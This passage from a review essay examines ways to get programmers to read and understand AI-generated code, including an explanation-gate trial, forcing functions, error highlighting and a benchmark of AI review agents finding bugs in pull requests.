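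Sankaranarayanan also combines the results into a single measure of "epistemic debt", the gap between what people have built and what they can fix. This is 92.4 − 23.1 = 69.3 points for the unrestricted group and 89.1 − 61.5 = 27.6 for the gate group. The measure is hard to interpret because it subtracts a share of people from an average test score, and a group could reduce its debt by building a worse application. The repair rates alone are more informative.

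The trial also produced some direct evidence of skimming. In screen recordings, members of the unrestricted group who only gave the model orders rarely scrolled through its code before clicking "Apply". One gate user said they were "going to just click 'Apply' and move on" until the window made them realise they didn't know why the code worked.

The six people in the unrestricted group who repaired the fault had asked the model for explanations an average of 4.2 times, compared with 0.4 times for the other 20. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern in quiz scores. Some programmers impose a gate on themselves. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) quotes a student who rewrote AI code and made sure they understood it before using it. People who choose to do this may do well because they are curious or skilled, so Sankaranarayanan's randomized trial is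 stronger evidence that requiring explanations helps.

### What the gate cost

Gate users took 16.4 minutes longer to build the application than people with unrestricted AI, or about a third more time. The median user spent 14.2 minutes at the gate. People needed an average of 2.4 attempts each time, and 72% at first described the gate as annoying or an obstacle. Gate users still finished about 24 minutes sooner than people who wrote the code by hand. They scored slightly lower on the test than the unrestricted group, but the difference could be due to chance.

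With the gate, ten more of every 26 users repaired the fault, or one more for every 2.6 users. Each user spent an extra 16.4 minutes, so the gate required about 43 minutes of extra work for each additional person who could fix the fault. That is reasonable on a programming course, where students are supposed to learn how the code works. At a company, whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how often programmers have to manage without AI. Most people whose program started losing data would ask the AI to find the cause, and a current model would probably spot a missing `await` because it is a well-known mistake.

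### A question that pointed to the fault

The gate's questions always covered state updates, and the fault was in a state update. The sample answer scored 3 describes waiting for the database, and the one scored 5 describes reversing a failed change. Sankaranarayanan later removed the code for both. A gate user who had given a similar answer had therefore practised explaining the missing lines.

Of the gate users who repaired the fault, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. Sankaranarayanan takes this as a sign that explaining the code had given them a lasting understanding of it. But they may instead have learned from the question which part of the program mattered. Memory may also have helped, because the repair meant restoring something that had been there an hour earlier. Memory helped when Oertel and colleagues asked people to find faults in their own code, too.

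If people learn only the parts of the code they have to explain, the result is still useful, but only when the questions cover the right parts. Testing a second fault elsewhere, such as in the course search or the total number of credits, would help show whether learning is limited in this way. If gate users also repaired that fault more often, the benefit would extend beyond the question they had practised answering.

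### Explaining, waiting and getting feedback

The gate delayed people, made them write explanations and gave them comments on what they had misunderstood. Any of these could have helped. By Sankaranarayanan's measure, gate users spent 36.3 minutes actively thinking about the code, including time at the gate, compared with 18.5 minutes for the unrestricted group. Sankaranarayanan accepts that the interruption itself may have contributed.

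Separating these effects would require more groups. One group could wait two minutes with the code on the screen before "Apply" started to work. Another could write explanations that nobody graded. If the waiting group repaired the fault as often as the gate group, a simple timer would work as well as the gate, without the second model.

Research on learning suggests that the extra time may matter a good deal. In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 92 people exactly 60 minutes to practise calculus. Some only solved problems, while others also had to explain each solution to a language model, which graded the explanation. The explainers completed an average of 16.9 problems and the others 58.9, but both groups improved by about 9 percentage points on a later test. The paper also cites two earlier experiments in which explaining lost its advantage once the comparison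 group spent the same time on extra practice.

Explaining did have one benefit that extra practice did not. Some test questions left out information needed to answer them, and the explainers' written reasoning on those questions scored 11.9 points higher. Noticing missing information is valuable when checking a suggestion. But the explainers were not significantly better at choosing the correct answer, "not enough information", so they may mainly have become better at writing explanations.

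The benefit may also depend on what people are trying to learn. *No Causal Self-Explanation Effect for Factual Knowledge* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 208 people, found that explaining made-up facts did not improve memory compared with re-reading them. Explaining could still be better than re-reading for code, because code has causes and effects to work out and a list of facts may not.

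People can also change how they use AI without having to explain anything. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), Maier, Schwabe and colleagues report an experiment in which 704 people worked on fractions, most of them practising with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Some saw messages between problems about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their skills. These messages roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and improved scores on a later test without AI. Offering more points for using less help had no detectable effect. Fractions are very different from web programming, but the result is a reason to try less demanding interventions alongside the gate. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) compares seven other techniques for novice programmers.

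### Correct explanations of incorrect code

Participants in the repair task knew that something was wrong, because courses were vanishing. Sankaranarayanan did not measure whether having to explain code before inserting it helped people notice errors that nobody had pointed out.

A programmer could explain a faulty suggestion accurately and still accept it. In the railway's fare function, she might write that the code compares the passenger's age with 12, halves the price if the age is lower and otherwise charges the full amount. That explanation is accurate and describes cause and effect, so it would probably pass unless the grader had the rule that 12-year-olds travel at half price. Writing the explanation might remind her of the rule, but it would be better to ask her what the code charges a 12-year-old and what the fare should be.

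The trial's closest measure of escaped errors is the test score at the end of the building phase. On the 12 equally weighted tests, the scores correspond to an average of about 0.9 failures in the unrestricted group and 1.3 in the gate group. This gives no sign that explaining the code led people to leave fewer errors in it, although 12 tests can detect only fairly obvious failures.

One of those tests, similar to the fare example, checked whether the application handled back-to-back classes correctly. A class that ends at 10:00 doesn't overlap with one that starts at 10:00, but a program that uses `<=` where it needs `<` will report a conflict. Comparing the groups on that test alone would be a small but relevant check. A stronger experiment would plant attention checks among the suggestions, as Clover did, and count how many people accepted them with the gate on and with it off.

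### Answers written to get through

The gate stopped many empty answers. Participants made 412 attempts in 172 encounters with it, so if everyone eventually got through, the grader rejected 240. About 62% of the rejected answers, or roughly 150, only repeated the original request or the names in the code. The grader in Chen and colleagues' experiment likewise rejected "Because it is what it is" as an explanation of a calculus problem.

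Language models seem to grade such answers about as consistently as people do. Chen and colleagues compared their model's grades with those of two people on 160 explanations, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.78 between the model and the grades the two people settled on, and 0.70 between the two people.

The comments that accompany a rejection may be a bigger weakness. Sankaranarayanan told the grader not to reveal the answer, but one of the sample comments names the React function that the student should discuss. A student could add that name to her next attempt without understanding much more. People passed on their second attempt in 85 of the 172 encounters. Sankaranarayanan thinks the feedback helped them understand, but some may have just followed the hint. At least one participant kept giving circular answers and then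 failed to repair the fault.

A programmer could also ask the assistant that wrote the code to explain it, and submit that explanation as her own. She would get a high grade, perhaps without having read the code or the explanation. Such habits would probably become more common with use. Participants met the gate six or seven times in one session, with a researcher monitoring them, whereas a working programmer might meet it that often in a morning. If reviewers check less as they get used to an agent, as Yu and colleagues suspect, they could also get used to answering the same question every time.

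### Experts and large changes

Sankaranarayanan warns that the gate might only hinder experts, who already know what `await` does and would pass quickly while learning little. One proposed solution is to require less explanation as a user's skill improves.

But a programmer can know a language well without knowing a particular program. Before the website task, Balepur and colleagues gave their participants a quiz on web programming. Among those who used an agent, participants with higher quiz scores understood the finished code better but were no more successful at extending it without the agent. The agent showed its users what it had changed and summarised its work, but they still lost understanding. All the participants were students, so the results may not apply to senior engineers. But they suggest that a gate should consider how well someone knows the program as well as how well she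 can code.

The gate is harder to apply to agents, because they can change dozens of functions at once. Participants spent roughly two minutes at the gate each time. At that rate, explaining 40 functions one by one would take about 80 minutes, which could easily cancel out the time the agent saved. A single explanation of the whole change would be quicker but too general to cover a wrong sign in one line.

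A gate could instead ask a few specific questions about a large change. *VibeJam* (2026) describes a platform for studying how people build websites with agents. GPT-5.2 wrote 27 questions about websites that users had just made, and a manual check found all of them factually accurate. Users scored 76% on average, versus 50% for random guessing. They did well on what the website contained (87.5%) but much worse on which functions were in its code (62.5%).

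Questions like these would be easy to produce, but they cover very little of a large change. If one of 40 functions contains a fault and the gate's questions cover three functions chosen at random, the chance that they include the faulty one is 3 in 40, or 7.5%. The questions would therefore have to work mainly as a spot check, giving people a reason to read the whole change in case they are asked about any part of it.

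A company could also reserve the slowest checks for code where mistakes would do the most harm. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon. Changes to about 335 critical systems required review by two people and formal documentation and approval. Like the gate's explanation, written documentation is a weaker check if the programmer lets an AI write it.

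## Other ways to get suggestions read, or to catch errors without reading

The Explanation Gate stops a programmer after the AI has given its answer. Other remedies make people think before they see the answer, direct their attention to likely errors, or leave the checking to software. Having the AI explain its answer is no substitute. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites experiments in which explanations made people rely on an AI more, whether or not it was right.

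### Thinking before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person reason about it. Doctors use checklists and compulsory pauses this way when diagnosing patients. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether such steps stop people from following an AI's wrong advice.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. On a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, while others met one of three forcing steps:

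- They chose an answer themselves, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
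| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

This is direct evidence on errors. Forcing reduced over-compliance by a quarter, but people working without AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong.

Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all questions, probably because it also led people to reject some good advice. The AI was right three-quarters of the time, so the table implies these accuracy rates when it was right:

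shown immediately: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 0.72

with a forcing step: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.67

Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If both effects stayed the same for other tools, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when a tool was wrong more than about 21% of the time. The 5-point loss could be due to chance, and this calculation gives equal weight to accepting a wrong suggestion and rejecting a correct one. A programmer who rejects a correct line usually loses only the time it takes to write it herself, so forcing might still be worthwhile with a much more accurate tool.

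The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so a 30-second wait may work about as well as making people answer first. This adds to the suspicion that delay explains part of the Explanation Gate's benefit.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. They warn that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who chose the right ingredient to remove from 8% to 29% among people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring that enjoyment, and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The gap was clearer on the harder task of getting both the ingredient and its replacement right, where the share rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among the rest.

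### Questioning the AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps in AI-assisted writing. They gave 214 people five tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes. For each task, the AI provided a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft.

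Participants read the plan and the draft, completed their group's step, and then wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers checked whether the feedback identified the planted error.

| Group | People | Step before giving feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose a step of the plan and identify what the AI had assumed |
| What if | 50 | Choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed |
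| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions question, then the what-if question |

The assumptions group missed the fewest planted errors and the what-if group missed the most. The difference was significant (p = 0.008), and the reported effect size corresponds to a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points. But no group differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance, although the study shows only that people missed fewer errors with it than with the what-if question.

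A second analysis, which adjusts for the task and for differences between people, makes the result harder to interpret. The odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions question were 0.45 times those in the control group (p = 0.002). People also did better on the tasks with planted errors in this analysis, but worse in the unadjusted results. Both reversals would make sense if the statistical model predicted inaccurate feedback and the paper mislabelled it as accurate. In that case, the assumptions question did help. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for either view.

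Participants rated answering both questions as the most helpful, but the group that answered both did not catch significantly more errors than any other group.

The assumptions question could still suit code. A programmer who is asked what the fare function assumes about a passenger aged exactly 12 has to think about the railway's rule, which the Explanation Gate's question doesn't require.

### Withholding the machine's answer

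If a machine's list of problems narrows a reviewer's search, the simplest remedy is to hide the list until she has finished her own review. Tufano and colleagues recommend this, but nobody seems to have tested whether it increases the number of faults found in code. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which one group answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, but the task was much simpler than a code review.

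Withholding the list means the reviewer has to search the whole change herself and then read the list, so the tool can improve the review but not shorten it. A team that bought the tool to save time may not keep doing this.

An editor could apply the same idea to inline completions by showing them only when the programmer asks. If she has already decided on `<=`, a suggestion with `<` will look wrong. But if she asks because she doesn't know what to write, she still has nothing to compare the suggestion with.

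In "Lead and Reveal", a technique for novices, the person works through the structure of a solution before the complete code appears. Ghosh and colleagues report that it was the most effective of the techniques compared in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*. That research was about keeping learners engaged and building their skills, so it doesn't show whether fewer errors get through.

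### Explaining the work to other people

Michael Fagan's formal code inspections, which IBM introduced in the 1970s, included a role called the reader. The reader paraphrased the code aloud, piece by piece, while the rest of the team followed along and looked for errors.

The reader had an audience that knew what the program was for, unlike someone typing an explanation into the Explanation Gate. If he said "children under 12 pay half", a colleague who knew the railway's rule could object at once. Paraphrasing also made it hard to skip a line unnoticed.

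It's unclear how much the reader contributed to the high detection rates of those inspections, because the moderators and checklists may have helped too. Inspections also took up several people's time at once. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* describes the lighter process that replaced them, in which a few reviewers comment on a change at different times. Bringing the reader back for every change would be impractical when agents produce code faster than people can read it silently, let alone aloud.

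STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying something similar with research papers. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (STOC 2027 program committee, 2026) requires each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work. The committee is concerned that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rule is an experiment, and there is no evidence yet on whether it reduces errors. An author could read out an AI-written explanation, although it is harder to sound convincing about a proof one doesn't understand than to paste in text.

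### Smaller suggestions and practice at spotting wrong ones

Hutchison and colleagues limited Clover to one-line suggestions because students find large blocks of generated code hard to understand and debug. They had no comparison group with longer suggestions, so their experiment doesn't show whether the limit helped. Su and colleagues describe a related proposal to split code into meaningful segments and show them one after another. Their own experiment on gradual display measured eye movements and comprehension, but not errors found.

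Small suggestions also have a drawback. When a 20-line function arrives line by line, the programmer makes 20 decisions instead of one and may never read the function as a whole. Each line can look fine even if the lines don't work together.

A tool could also train people with quizzes that mix right and wrong completions. A programmer would say which suggestions she would accept, and the tool would then tell her the answers. No published experiment seems to have tested such quizzes. If the limit Becker and colleagues found in their letter-search experiments also applies here, people would mainly get better at spotting the errors they had practised on, so a quiz would need to include many kinds of error.

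The quiz questions would also need clear answers. Hutchison and colleagues call Clover's planted lines "inconsistent" rather than incorrect, because a student can sometimes make one work by changing the code around it. For example, `count--` is wrong in a loop that counts up but right if the student rewrites the loop to count down. A separate quiz could set the surrounding code in advance, and it would avoid planting errors in real work, where someone might leave one in.

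### Highlighting the parts most likely to be wrong

Highlighting marks the parts of a suggestion that most need attention, as a spelling checker marks misspelled words. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing what to mark.

The first used the language model's own probabilities to highlight unlikely tokens. But a low probability often means only that several choices would have been fine. A variable, for instance, can have many good names, so any one of them may be improbable. A model can also give a high probability to a wrong token.

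The second method highlighted what people were likely to change. Nine programmers had repaired the same suggestions, with six working on each, and the tool marked every token that at least four of the six had edited. The highlights were therefore close to an answer key, but a real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had repaired.

Thirty employees of a large technology company then completed three short Python tasks, one with each kind of highlighting and one with none. They started from faulty code written by Codex, an early OpenAI model, and had up to 10 minutes per task.

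| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens people had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Left an error that the tests didn't cover (one task) | 2 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 9 |

Highlighting likely edits clearly changed behaviour. Participants kept 35% of the marked tokens, compared with 54% of the same tokens when nothing was marked. They also finished significantly faster than with the probability highlights. But the differences in tests passed could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that either kind of highlighting helps people remove more errors.

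Probability highlights had no detectable benefit. They often marked comparison operators such as `<=`, so they might have pointed to the fault in the fare function. But they also marked so much correct code that one participant said "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

The last row of the table comes from a task in which Codex's function added an unwanted 0 to every answer. Deleting the highlighted 0 was enough to pass all the tests, but the function still handled one unusual input wrongly. Galletta's students missed more of the errors that their spelling checker didn't underline, and highlights in code could have the same effect. In this task, similar shares of each group left the unusual-input error in, but with about ten people per group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. People also knew they had to get the code working, so the experiment doesn't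 show whether highlights would alert someone who assumed a suggestion was correct.

### Friction on every change, or only on risky ones

All these steps slow people down, and a step that helps when used once may stop helping when people face it all day. Suppose a programmer accepts 200 suggestions a day, one of which is wrong, and the editor makes her pause for 30 seconds and confirm each one. The pauses take 100 minutes, and confirming is the right response 199 times out of 200. With so little practice at refusing, she may eventually confirm without thinking, and the pauses would then delay her without catching errors.

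The forcing experiments were too short to test this. Buçinca and colleagues' participants answered 26 questions in about 15 minutes. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people given the assumptions question examined more steps of the plan on average than they had to, which is the opposite of clicking through. But they saw the question only five times, and they could earn a bonus for good feedback.

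Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest forcing steps only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. If the editor interrupted the programmer for 20 of her 200 suggestions, the pauses would take 10 minutes, and each interruption would be unusual enough to notice. However, the wrong suggestion has to be among those 20, and if the editor chose them at random, the chance of that would be 10%.

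Teams can often tell which suggestions would do serious damage if they were wrong, even though it is hard to predict which ones are wrong. They can therefore require slow checks where an error would do the most harm, as Amazon did for its critical systems, regardless of how confident the AI is. The danger is that people will assume a change is safe because it didn't trigger a slow check. No study described here has compared how many errors escape when only some changes get slow checks with how many escape when every change does.

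Software could do much of the routine checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving each kind of error to the simplest mechanism that can detect it. By that principle, nobody should spend a compulsory pause looking for a misspelled function name that a compiler would reject.

### Tests and review agents instead of human reading

Some teams want automatic tests and AI reviewers to check the code that AI agents write, instead of relying on people to read it. In a "lights-off" software factory, people would hardly be involved.

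*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* describes a study of 22 professional analysts who first checked what the AI had done and, only when something looked wrong, checked whether its results made sense. Tests run every time, even when nothing looks wrong, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought to include, as the Python task with the unwanted 0 shows. An agent that misreads the railway's rule as "under 12" can also write a test that expects full fare at 12, and its faulty function will pass.

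*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) measures how many bugs AI reviewers catch. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 public projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had found about half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and the rest were found afterwards. Review agents were not told that each pull request contained a bug, and listed the problems they found in order of severity. Three language models then judged whether each list included the known bug.

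The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, listed the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. It listed 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The averages below compare Claude Opus 5 with a model from five months earlier.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Known bug in the first comment | 36% | 42% |
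| Known bug in the first five comments | 48% | 72% |
| Comments per review | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Cost per review | $1.22 | $2.97 |

Part of the improvement came from longer lists of comments. The newer model was 6 points better than the older one with its first comment and 24 points better with its first five, but the older model seldom wrote five comments.

The longer lists make false alarms important, but the benchmark doesn't measure how common they are. About one in eight of Claude Opus 5's comments matched the known bug. The others may have been unrecorded bugs, useful advice or mistakes. Because every pull request contained a bug, the benchmark can't show how often an agent would object to a correct change. In a factory without people, other agents would presumably act on those objections and might break working code.

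Agents can also look at a bug without recognising it. Across the six strongest models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and only about 8% of their steps involved running code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. This looks much like over-compliance in people.

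Detection was up to 25.5% lower on 800 further pull requests from two large private codebases. Fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, and finding them took more knowledge of the project. The models may also have seen some of the public projects' bug fixes during training, which could inflate the public results.

The benchmark's researchers calculate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs, 10 points more than the agent alone. That gain depends on how many bugs human reviewers catch, and the researchers set this at about half by the way they chose the bugs. If reviewers catch a share h before merging, they add h × (1 − 0.796) to what the agent finds:

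| Share of bugs that reviewers catch | Agent alone | Agent and reviewers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 68% | 2 points |
| 50% | 72% | 82% | 10 points |
| 80% | 77% | 93% | 16 points |

On these figures, a reviewer who skims and catches one bug in ten adds almost nothing to what a good agent catches, while a careful reviewer adds a lot. The calculation assumes that people search as thoroughly with the agent's list as without it, which Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt. It also leaves out bugs nobody has found yet.

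The researchers conclude that agents are not ready to replace human review in general. They would skip human review only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm, and would have an accountable person make the final decision on anything important. They expect that boundary to move as models improve, and advise each team to set it by testing agents on bugs from its own code.
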